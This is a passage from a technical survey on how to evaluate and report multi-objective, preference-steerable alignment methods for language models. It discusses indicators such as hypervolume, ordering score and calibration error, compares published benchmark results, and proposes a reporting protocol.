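Grids for three objectives can be even more lopsided. Xie and colleagues evaluated their three-objective models at 36 preference vectors, 30 on the edges of the triangle of possible weights and six in the interior. Five sixths of the vectors averaged in their mean inner product therefore put no weight on at least one objective. If users' preferences were spread evenly over the triangle, almost none would lie on an edge.

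An average can also hide poor results for a minority, as it can in training. Lee and colleagues prove that if some users each lose a fixed amount and the rest each gain that amount, expected utility rises whenever fewer than half of users lose. Reporting the return at each preference vector would show the losses, and with two objectives the returns fit on a small chart.

A developer with a deployed model could estimate $p$ from the settings users choose, instead of assuming that users are distributed like the grid. These settings may not reflect preferences accurately, because some users may keep the default or choose a setting without understanding it. Without such data, a paper can report expected utility under a few plausible distributions, such as one with mostly moderate users and one with many users at the extremes.

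### Whether scores move in the requested direction

A user who raises the weight on helpfulness expects a more helpful answer, and a perfect policy would never give a less helpful one. Suppose the best policy scores $(a,b)$ at weight $w$ and $(a',b')$ at a higher weight $w'$. Each is at least as good as the other at its own weight, so

$$wa+(1-w)b\ge wa'+(1-w)b'$$

$$w'a'+(1-w')b'\ge w'a+(1-w')b$$

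Adding these inequalities and rearranging gives $a'-a\ge b'-b$. If helpfulness fell, harmlessness would fall at least as much, so the new policy would be worse on both objectives and could not be the best policy at $w'$.

*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently an objective's score rises with its weight. The benchmark has 19 simulated city-planning problems with two to five objectives, in which a policy allocates resources to competing demands. It raises each objective's weight from 0 to 1 in steps, fills in the remaining weights at random, and records the objective's score at each step. It then calculates Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ between the weight and the score, converts it to $(\rho+1)/2$, and averages over objectives and repetitions. The resulting ordering score is 1 for perfect order, 0 for reversed order, and 0.5 on average for random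 order.

Model A has an ordering score of 1, and its faulty copy has 0. The measure uses only the order of scores, so adding a constant or changing the units has no effect. But a model whose helpfulness rose only from 5.00 to 5.01 would also score 1.

Repeated results also barely affect the ordering score. B's helpfulness scores are 4, 4, 6, 7 and 7. Jiang and colleagues describe the measure as a correlation between weights and scores, which would give B 0.97. Their published algorithm instead compares the scores with a sorted copy of the same scores, which gives B a perfect 1 even though its five settings produce only three distinct results. Researchers should therefore report the range of scores and the number of distinct results alongside the ordering score.

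Jiang and colleagues also report the proportion of non-dominated solutions, the share of requests whose results are not dominated by any other request's result. Hypervolume depends only on the non-dominated results, so a policy can have a high hypervolume even if most of its answers are poor. The proportion indicates how reliable a single request is. However, a model that always returns the same result gets a perfect score, and when averages are noisy, a tiny difference can make a point count as dominated.

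The two measures revealed several failures that hypervolume missed:

- On one five-objective problem, a method called Pareto Set Learning reached 99% of the ideal hypervolume and an ordering score of 0.98, but only 22% of its results were undominated.
- On another problem, the same method had a slightly larger hypervolume than Jiang and colleagues' own method (0.92 against 0.90 of the ideal). Its share of undominated results was 27% against 86%, and its ordering score was 0.65 against 0.92.
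- On one of the largest problems, with 100 resources and 100 demands, a graph-based network had about four times the hypervolume of a plain one. Its ordering score was only 0.54, close to what random order would give, while the plain network scored 0.82.

Each figure averages five training runs, and results on the hardest problems varied widely. The problems also have little in common with writing answers to prompts. Still, the results show that a method can improve its front while getting worse at following requests.

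A stricter test is whether the result moves by the right amount. Jiang, Sunder and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Pareto Steering for Multi-Task Speech LLMs*, propose a preference calibration error based on distances from specialist models. With two objectives and a weight of 0.75 on the first, the distance to that objective's specialist should be 25% of the total distance to both specialists. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and target shares.

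They measure distance in training losses, but the same calculation works for average rewards. At a weight of 0.75, A's $(7,4)$ is 3.6 from $(9,1)$ and 7.8 from $(1,9)$. These are 32% and 68% of the total distance, so the calibration error is 0.13. Returning $(9,1)$ would give an error of 0.5, although it has the higher weighted sum. The two measures disagree because 0.75 sets a rate of exchange between the objectives in the weighted sum, but a position between the specialists in the calibration error.

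In tests on speech transcription and word timing, training with the stated preference as the loss weights gave an average calibration error of 0.062. With the weights adjusted during training, the lowest error in each run averaged 0.025. The adjustment uses the same mismatch that the error measures, and each result comes from a single run, so these results are weak evidence that users would notice a difference.

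### How training can abandon preferences

*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) studies a training shortcut that can make a steerable policy neglect most preferences. The shortcut comes from goal-reaching tasks. If a robot aims for one place and ends up in another, the algorithm can store the attempt as a successful trip to the second place. The multi-objective version replaces the requested preference with the trade-off the agent achieved.

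This substitution is harder to justify for preferences. A robot that ends up somewhere has reached that place, but a simulated hopper that falls over after a few steps has achieved some ratio of speed to energy use without showing how to serve anyone who wants that ratio. Over many episodes, the relabelling trains the policy on a narrow set of preferences.

Bonin and colleagues tested four algorithms in nine environments, mostly simulated walking and swimming robots with two or three objectives. Nearly all of the 36 algorithm-environment pairs had at least 16 training runs with and without relabelling. Relabelling reduced expected utility in 19 pairs, by as much as four standard deviations, and improved it in one. The other 16 showed no clear effect.

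Part of the apparent harm from standard relabelling came from an arbitrary zero point in the usual formula, which replaces negative scores with zero before turning them into weights. An energy cost is always negative, so it could never receive any weight. Scaling each objective by its minimum and maximum removed the harm in one environment (from −1.41 standard deviations to +0.04). The 19 harmful cases are those that remained after this correction.

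To see which preferences suffered, Bonin and colleagues used two measures. Effective coverage counts how many distinct trade-offs a front offers, giving less credit to points that suit few preferences. If point $k$ is the best choice for a share $\rho_k$ of the preferences, then

$$C=\exp\left(-\sum_k\rho_k\ln\rho_k\right)$$

Over the full range of weights, each of B's three distinct points suits a third of preferences, so B's effective coverage is 3, compared with about 3.5 for A. Abandoned preference mass is the share of preferences for which a policy's utility is less than 90% of a baseline policy's.

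Relabelling lowered effective coverage from 2.6 to 1.9 on average. In the harmed combinations, the policies abandoned 69% of preferences. Abandoned mass tracked the harm more closely (rank correlation −0.73) than effective coverage did (0.40). In one of the worst cases, the front kept its variety but lost value everywhere, so effective coverage did not reflect that the policy had abandoned every preference. The correlation for abandoned mass is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers calculated abandoned mass and expected utility from the same fronts. They acknowledge that abandoned mass restates the harm and does not independently explain it.

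Their training experiments give better evidence about the cause. In one environment, relabelling half the data did no harm, but relabelling all of it lowered expected utility by 3.5 standard deviations. Blending 25% of the achieved trade-off with 75% of the requested preference restored 16 of the 19 harmed combinations and cut abandoned mass from 69% to 6%.

The study did not include language models, so whether they would fail in the same way is unknown. Its measures would also need care with reward-model scores, because "90% of the baseline's utility" depends on where zero is set. In the running example, with A as the baseline and the best point chosen from each set, B abandons two of the five preferences. Adding 10 to every harmlessness score reduces this to one. Using a fixed shortfall as the threshold, such as one standard deviation of the starting model's scores, would avoid this problem.

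### Users who do not think in weighted sums

All of these returns assume that a user values a result by its weighted sum. Some users would instead want to avoid a large shortfall on anything they care about. The Tchebycheff method, a smooth version of which Jiang, Wang and colleagues used to train their own policies, fits such users better. With an ideal of 9 on both objectives, the largest weighted shortfalls are as follows, and lower is better:

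| Weight on helpfulness | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |

A now answers every request with the right point. At a weight of 0.75, $(7,4)$ has a shortfall of 1.5 and $(9,1)$ has a shortfall of 2, so A's choice of $(7,4)$ is better for this user. The loss of 0.2 in mean inner product counts as a fault only if we assume that users add up weighted scores. A researcher who trains with one utility function and evaluates with another may therefore mistake a difference in assumptions for poor steering.

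Non-linear preferences also raise the question of what the user is judging. A utility function $u$ can apply to the average scores or to each response:

$$u\left(\mathbb E[\mathbf r]\right)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathbb E\left[u(\mathbf r)\right]$$

If a user's preference is a weighted sum of the scores, applying it to each prompt and averaging the results gives the same value as applying it to the average scores. For other functions, the two methods can rank models differently. Suppose a user judges by the lower of two scores. One model scores $(9,1)$ on half the prompts and $(1,9)$ on the rest, while another always scores $(4,4)$. Averaging the lower score over prompts favors the second model, 4 to 1, but taking the lower of the average scores favors the first, 5 to 4.

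| Model | Utility of the average scores | Average utility of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Alternates between extremes | 5 | 1 |
| Always gives (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The utility of the average suits an operator who cares about totals across many users, while the average utility suits someone who is affected by each individual answer, like the patients in Hayes and colleagues' example. A published front contains only average scores, so nobody can calculate the average utility from it. Researchers need to keep the scores of individual responses and apply the utility function to each one before averaging.

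Reward models make that calculation harder because their zero point can differ from one prompt to the next. A harmlessness score of 4 may be good on one prompt and poor on another, so a rule such as "at least 4 on every response" has no consistent meaning. Subtracting the starting model's score on the same prompt corrects for this, but the rule then requires a minimum improvement rather than a minimum standard. A minimum standard requires scores on an absolute scale, which human raters or a judge model can give when they have written criteria for each score.

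## Comparing methods and reporting the result

Every choice discussed so far, from the scorers to the reference point, can affect which method looks best. Lee and colleagues report four measures over five training seeds in their evaluation of MAESTRO, their steerable model, so readers can check how much support each claim has.

### One comparison in detail

Lee and colleagues trained every method on the same data, starting from Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters. They tested eleven preference vectors and limited answers to 128 tokens, or about a hundred words. The table gives means and standard deviations over the seeds for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. The last column, which isn't in the paper, is the sum of the minimum return and the preference gap. This equals the average return at the preference each method serves best.

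| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Minimum return | Preference gap | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 ± 0.08 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.02 | 2.03 ± 0.04 | 2.33 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 ± 0.11 | 1.12 ± 0.02 | 0.41 ± 0.02 | 2.00 ± 0.05 | 2.41 |
| RiC | 6.60 ± 0.22 | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.02 ± 0.08 | 2.16 ± 0.15 | 2.19 |
| Panacea | 7.72 ± 0.32 | 0.77 ± 0.06 | 0.32 ± 0.07 | 1.25 ± 0.07 | 1.56 |
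| MAESTRO | 10.59 ± 0.22 | 1.32 ± 0.04 | 0.76 ± 0.03 | 1.16 ± 0.02 | 1.92 |

MAESTRO leads on all four published measures, and luck in training is unlikely to explain it. With five runs per method, the standard error of a difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{5}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two standard deviations. MAESTRO's hypervolume lead over Bone Soups is 1.12, about ten standard errors. Its narrowest lead, on preference gap over Panacea, is 0.08, a little under three. MAESTRO also leads on all four measures for humor and helpfulness, with a hypervolume of 8.87 against 6.98 for Bone Soups.

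However, three of the other four methods have a higher best return than MAESTRO. MAESTRO's preference gap is 0.84 smaller than Bone Soups', but 0.49 of that difference comes from a lower maximum return rather than a higher minimum. An ideal model always has its highest return at one of the extreme preferences, so Bone Soups may be the better choice for some users who care about only one objective. A table of returns at each preference vector would show whether it is.

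MAESTRO's training targets the preferences with the lowest returns, so its lead on minimum return shows mainly that the training worked as intended. Hypervolume and mean inner product are better evidence that the model is an improvement, because MAESTRO does not optimise either directly.

The summarisation results are much less clear.

| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Minimum return | Preference gap | Highest return |
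|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.923 ± 0.024 | 0.329 ± 0.014 | −0.274 ± 0.006 | 1.958 ± 0.039 | 1.68 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 ± 0.026 | 0.645 ± 0.024 | −0.184 ± 0.004 | 2.256 ± 0.042 | 2.07 |
| RiC | 1.321 ± 0.035 | 0.331 ± 0.024 | −0.244 ± 0.012 | 1.324 ± 0.057 | 1.08 |
| Panacea | 0.790 ± 0.019 | 0.670 ± 0.015 | −0.618 ± 0.041 | 3.139 ± 0.035 | 2.52 |
| MAESTRO | 1.478 ± 0.111 | 0.604 ± 0.041 | −0.282 ± 0.028 | 2.153 ± 0.214 | 1.87 |

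Each of the four published measures has a different winner. MAESTRO and Bone Soups nearly tie on hypervolume, as noted earlier. The lead that Lee and colleagues claim for MAESTRO is 0.008, with a standard error of 0.05. MAESTRO's results also vary about four times as much between seeds as those of Bone Soups. A developer who could train only once might reasonably prefer Bone Soups, which has the best minimum return and the second-best inner product.

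Panacea has the highest mean inner product and the lowest hypervolume. It also has the highest best return and the lowest minimum, so it serves some preferences very well and others badly. The mean can hide that imbalance, while hypervolume is low for a front that does well on one objective and poorly on the other. RiC has the smallest preference gap mainly because its best return is the lowest of the five.

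### What the training costs include

Lee and colleagues say that MAESTRO matches or exceeds MORLHF, but their five-seed results don't include MORLHF. They base this claim on plotted fronts, without the means and standard deviations available for the other methods. They do report the resources needed to train each method.

| Method | GPU hours on BeaverTails |
|---|---|
| MORLHF, eleven models | 101.94 |
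| Panacea | 20.37 |
| RiC | 20.12 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 |

Running five seeds of MORLHF would take about 510 GPU hours. Running them at only three preference vectors, the two ends and the middle, would take about 140 GPU hours. The researchers could compare MAESTRO's return with MORLHF's at those vectors.

One MORLHF model takes 9.27 hours to train, almost the same as MAESTRO's single run, so MAESTRO saves time by training fewer models. The saving depends on the number of preference vectors in the grid. With five vectors, MORLHF would take about five times as long as MAESTRO instead of eleven times, and a developer who needs only one balance between objectives would save almost no time.

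Papers should report the initial compute separately from the compute needed for each extra preference vector. *ParetoHqD* reports 55.87 GPU hours for its own method with eleven vectors. Generating extra training data takes more than four fifths of that time, but the method does this only once, however many vectors it serves. Each additional model then takes less than one GPU hour, compared with about 455 for each MORLHF model on the same hardware.

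### How protocols differ

Tan and colleagues list the lack of a standard evaluation protocol as a limitation of the field. For example, three papers use different protocols even though they all study helpfulness and harmlessness with many of the same baselines.

| | Lee and colleagues | *ParetoHqD* | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, and a 1-billion-parameter model |
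| Grid for two objectives | 11 vectors, including both ends | 11 vectors, but 5 for MORLHF and MODPO | 6 vectors, without the ends |
| Test prompts | Test sets of 2,000 to 8,500, less a part used for tuning | 2,000 | Every fourth test prompt; 500 for the judge |
| Scorers | Training reward models, with held-out ones as a check | Training reward models | Training reward models and a judge model |
| Decoding | Up to 128 tokens | Up to 128 tokens, or 48 for summaries | Up to 128 tokens, temperature 1.0, top-p 0.9 |
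| Repeated training | 5 seeds, except for MORLHF | None reported | None reported |
| Reference point | 10% of the range below the lowest scores | None reported | The lowest scores in any experiment |
| Indicators | Hypervolume, mean inner product, minimum return, preference gap | Hypervolume, rate of collapsed responses | Hypervolume, IGD, maximum spread, preference compliance |

The papers differ even more with three objectives. *ParetoHqD* uses eleven vectors, three at the corners of the triangle of weights and eight in the interior, so it never represents users who care about exactly two objectives. In the grid that Xie and colleagues use, most vectors lie on the edges. Average returns from these two grids would describe very different groups of users, even if everything else matched.

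Unequal grids can also distort a comparison within one paper. On a straight front measured from its nadir, with both objectives running from 0 to 1, five evenly spaced points have a hypervolume of 0.375 and eleven have 0.45, so the larger grid alone adds 20%. *ParetoHqD* reports a hypervolume of 0.753 for its own method with eleven vectors and 0.507 for MODPO with five. The 48% lead is probably too large for the grid to explain, but a difference in grid size could easily change the result of a closer comparison.

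### When the same baseline changes places

Researchers who propose a new method want it to win, and in all three papers the new method usually does. Comparisons between two older methods are more informative because the researchers running them have no stake in the result. All three papers include RiC and Rewarded Soups, but they do not all rank them in the same order.

| Source and task | RiC's hypervolume | Rewarded Soups' hypervolume | Ratio |
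|---|---|---|---|
| *ParetoHqD*, harmlessness and helpfulness on HH-RLHF | 0.633 | 0.361 | 1.75 |
| Lee and colleagues, harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails | 6.60 | 8.79 | 0.75 |
| Lee and colleagues, humor and helpfulness on BeaverTails | 4.55 | 5.54 | 0.82 |
| Lee and colleagues, summarisation | 1.32 | 0.92 | 1.43 |

Tan and colleagues also find RiC ahead on HH-RLHF. At equal weights, it averages 0.66 on their reward models and 6.49 with their judge, compared with 0.29 and 6.18 for Rewarded Soups.

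The evaluation protocol cannot be the only reason for the reversal, because the order changes between tasks within Lee and colleagues' results, where the protocol stays the same. The scorers are not an obvious explanation either, because all three papers list the same reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness. The datasets and training differ. For example, Lee and colleagues gave RiC an initial learning rate 14 times as high as Tan and colleagues did.

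The methods' relative training times also differ between papers. GPU hours from different papers are not directly comparable, since *ParetoHqD* used older V100 chips and a larger training set, but the ratios within each paper are still informative. RiC took one seventh as many GPU hours as Rewarded Soups in *ParetoHqD*, but 9% more in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The two papers must therefore have trained at least one of these baselines very differently. Measuring the effect of the evaluation protocol would require scoring the same trained models under each protocol.

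Panacea's ranking also differs between papers. It beat Rewarded Soups on hypervolume in Zhong and colleagues' experiment but trails it in Lee and colleagues' results on BeaverTails. Lee and colleagues had to write their own version of Panacea, and although they tried three learning rates, their rewards and training settings also differed from the original ones. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that Panacea is hard to reproduce than that the method itself is worse.

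### Scores that hide what happened

A method can achieve a large hypervolume and still generate unusable text. *ParetoHqD* counts a response as collapsed if it repeats a short phrase more than three times or contains fewer than five words.

| Method | Hypervolume | Collapsed responses |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's own method | 0.753 | 7% |
| RiC | 0.633 | 42% |
| MODPO | 0.507 | 14% |
| MORLHF | 0.378 | 35% |
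| Rewarded Soups | 0.361 | 31% |
| Next-token mixing | 0.355 | 50% |

RiC comes second on hypervolume even though two fifths of its responses had collapsed. *ParetoHqD* attributes the collapse to weighted sums, but its own tests suggest that using a small, high-scoring training set matters more than how the method combines the objectives. Fine-tuning on the whole dataset, where ranking by a weighted sum excludes nothing, gave a collapse rate of 36%, about the same as MORLHF's. Fine-tuning on only 100 responses with the highest weighted sums gave 6.7%, close to the 6.1% from the paper's own selection rule.

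Tan and colleagues use an indicator called preference compliance, the average cosine of the angle between the preference vector and the reward vector:

$$\mathrm{PC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mathbf w_i\cdot\mathbf v_i}{\lVert\mathbf w_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf v_i\rVert}$$

The PLC paper reports that its method stays above 0.9 on BeaverTails and takes this as a sign of strict alignment with preferences. But 0.9 is easy to reach on the paper's grid, since a model that ignored every request and always returned equal positive scores would get 0.90 at the same six weights. Like the minimum return, the measure depends on each reward model's zero point. In the running example, A scores 0.99 and B 0.93, but adding 10 to every harmlessness score lowers these to 0.84 and 0.80.

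Percentages have a similar problem. Xie and colleagues report that their method improves hypervolume by 18.5% and mean inner product by 30.2% on a safety task. In the running example, A's mean inner product is 4% higher than B's, and adding the same 10 points reduces the lead to 2.5%. Raw differences, with the reward models named, are easier to interpret. One of Xie and colleagues' charts shows results for larger models with two baselines set to 0, because training them would have cost too much. A reader who misses the caption could mistake the zeros for real failures, so an empty space would be better.

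Error bars can mislead if they measure the wrong kind of variation. The ± values in Tan and colleagues' main results show how scores vary between test prompts, not between training runs. Their test of one setting, which controls how sharply PLC decides when to ignore a loss on one objective, suggests that this difference matters. At values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5, 1 and 5, the sum of the humor and helpfulness scores was 2.68, 2.72, 1.66, 2.38 and 1.77. The sum was lowest at 0.5, the value given in their list of training settings. Tan and colleagues conclude that low values work best. That may be right, but the dip at 0.5 and the recovery at 1 could also come from chance in training, and it would take repeated runs to find out.

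Tan and colleagues' main table covers only equal weights, which is a reasonable summary because the choice does not depend on the results. Picking each method's best weight vector after seeing the scores would introduce selection bias.

### How far the results reach

These experiments use small models that are old by the standards of 2026. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the Llama 3.1 model in Tan and colleagues' comparison dates from 2024. Xie and colleagues use models of up to 65 billion parameters, but they leave the large model unchanged and guide it with a smaller reward model. Their results show whether guidance carries over to a larger model, but training that model might give a different ranking.

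Tan and colleagues provide a small test of scale. Their judge ranked PLC and three rival methods in the same order at one billion and eight billion parameters. It gave PLC an average of 7.56 at the smaller size and 7.49 at the larger. Since the larger model should generally write better answers, the test may be too easy, or the answers too short, to show the difference. The ranking could still change on harder prompts with longer answers.

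The shared helpfulness and harmlessness reward models also limit the conclusions, because they are based on GPT-2, a language model released in 2019. A more capable model would probably be better at exploiting their errors, so a method that does not over-optimise against them at seven billion parameters might do so at a larger size.

Comparisons on newer models should also include a baseline with no multi-objective training. When Lee and colleagues wrote the preference vector into their starting model's prompt, its responses barely changed. When they trained MAESTRO on one pair of objectives and then changed only the prompt to describe another pair, its results covered four to five times as wide a range. Both pairs included helpfulness, so the second pair was not entirely new. A current model may already follow a request to be "80% harmless, 20% helpful" much better than Llama 2 did, which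 would leave less for multi-objective training to add.

Prompt wording also affects MAESTRO, which lost coverage at the extremes when Lee and colleagues removed the descriptions of the objectives and kept only the percentages.

### A reporting protocol

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by working in this order:

1. Measure conflict between the objectives on responses from the starting model. A short front may otherwise look like a failure of the method.
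2. Choose the training scorers and at least one held-out scorer per objective. A lead that disappears under new scorers may come from exploiting the old ones.
3. Fix one preference grid for every method, including the ends. Extra points raise hypervolume even when the models are no better.
4. Give each baseline a comparable tuning effort, and publish the settings tried. A badly tuned baseline makes any new method look good.
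5. Include a prompted starting model and a few models trained for single preference vectors. They show what the training adds and how much it gives up by sharing one model.
6. Use the same prompt wording and decoding settings throughout, and report answer length and collapse rate. Decoding alone can reverse a trade-off.
7. Select settings on one set of prompts and report scores on another. The best of many noisy scores is usually too high.
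8. Repeat the training, ideally with five seeds, and measure each run separately. Pooled runs describe a front that no single run produced.
9. Publish every average reward vector with its preference vector and standard errors, including dominated points. Readers can then calculate any indicator they prefer.
10. Fix the reference point and the scale of each objective before comparing methods. A weak baseline could otherwise change the ranking of two strong ones.
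11. Report hypervolume with the lowest and highest scores, the largest gap, epsilon and IGD+. Hypervolume alone cannot distinguish a better middle from longer ends.
12. Plot the return at each preference vector. Averages and minimums can hide which users gain and which lose.
13. Have people read and rate a sample of responses from both ends and the middle. All the automatic scorers may share the same fault.

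If the budget is too small for both repeated training and a finer grid of preference vectors, repeated training should come first. With eleven points from one run, readers cannot tell whether a second run would reverse the ranking of the methods. Five runs at three preference vectors would at least show this for those three.

### The verdicts on models A and B

The running example shows why a report needs several indicators. Model A tends to win when extreme preferences count heavily, and model B tends to win when balanced ones do. Counting wins would not show which model is better, because several rows measure nearly the same thing. Hypervolume appears twice with different reference points, and the distances use the pooled front of A and B.

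| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average helpfulness and harmlessness | 5.0 and 5.6 | 5.6 and 6.6 | B |
| Best helpfulness and harmlessness | 9 and 9 | 7 and 8 | A |
| Share of the other model's points covered | 0 | 3/5 | B |
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 47 | 51 | B |
| Hypervolume from (−3, −3) | 110 | 105 | A |
| Area under straight lines, from (0, 0) | 55 | 53 | A |
| Maximum spread | 11.3 | 4.2 | A |
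| Sparsity | 8.5 | 5 | B |
| Spacing | 0.84 | 0 | B |
| Largest step in helpfulness and harmlessness | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | A |
| IGD | 0.68 | 1.53 | A |
| IGD+ | 0.68 | 0.60 | B |
| Epsilon | 1 | 2 | A |
| Mean inner product on the five-point grid | 7.3 | 7.0 | A |
| Expected utility with evenly spread weights | 6.75 | 6.83 | B |
| Minimum scalarised return | 5.5 | 6.5 | B |
| Preference gap | 3.5 | 1.5 | B |
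| Largest shortfall from the best available return | 1 | 2 | A |
| Ordering score, by the published algorithm | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Preference compliance | 0.99 | 0.93 | A |
| Effective coverage | 3.5 | 3 | A |
| Distinct results from five settings | 5 | 3 | A |
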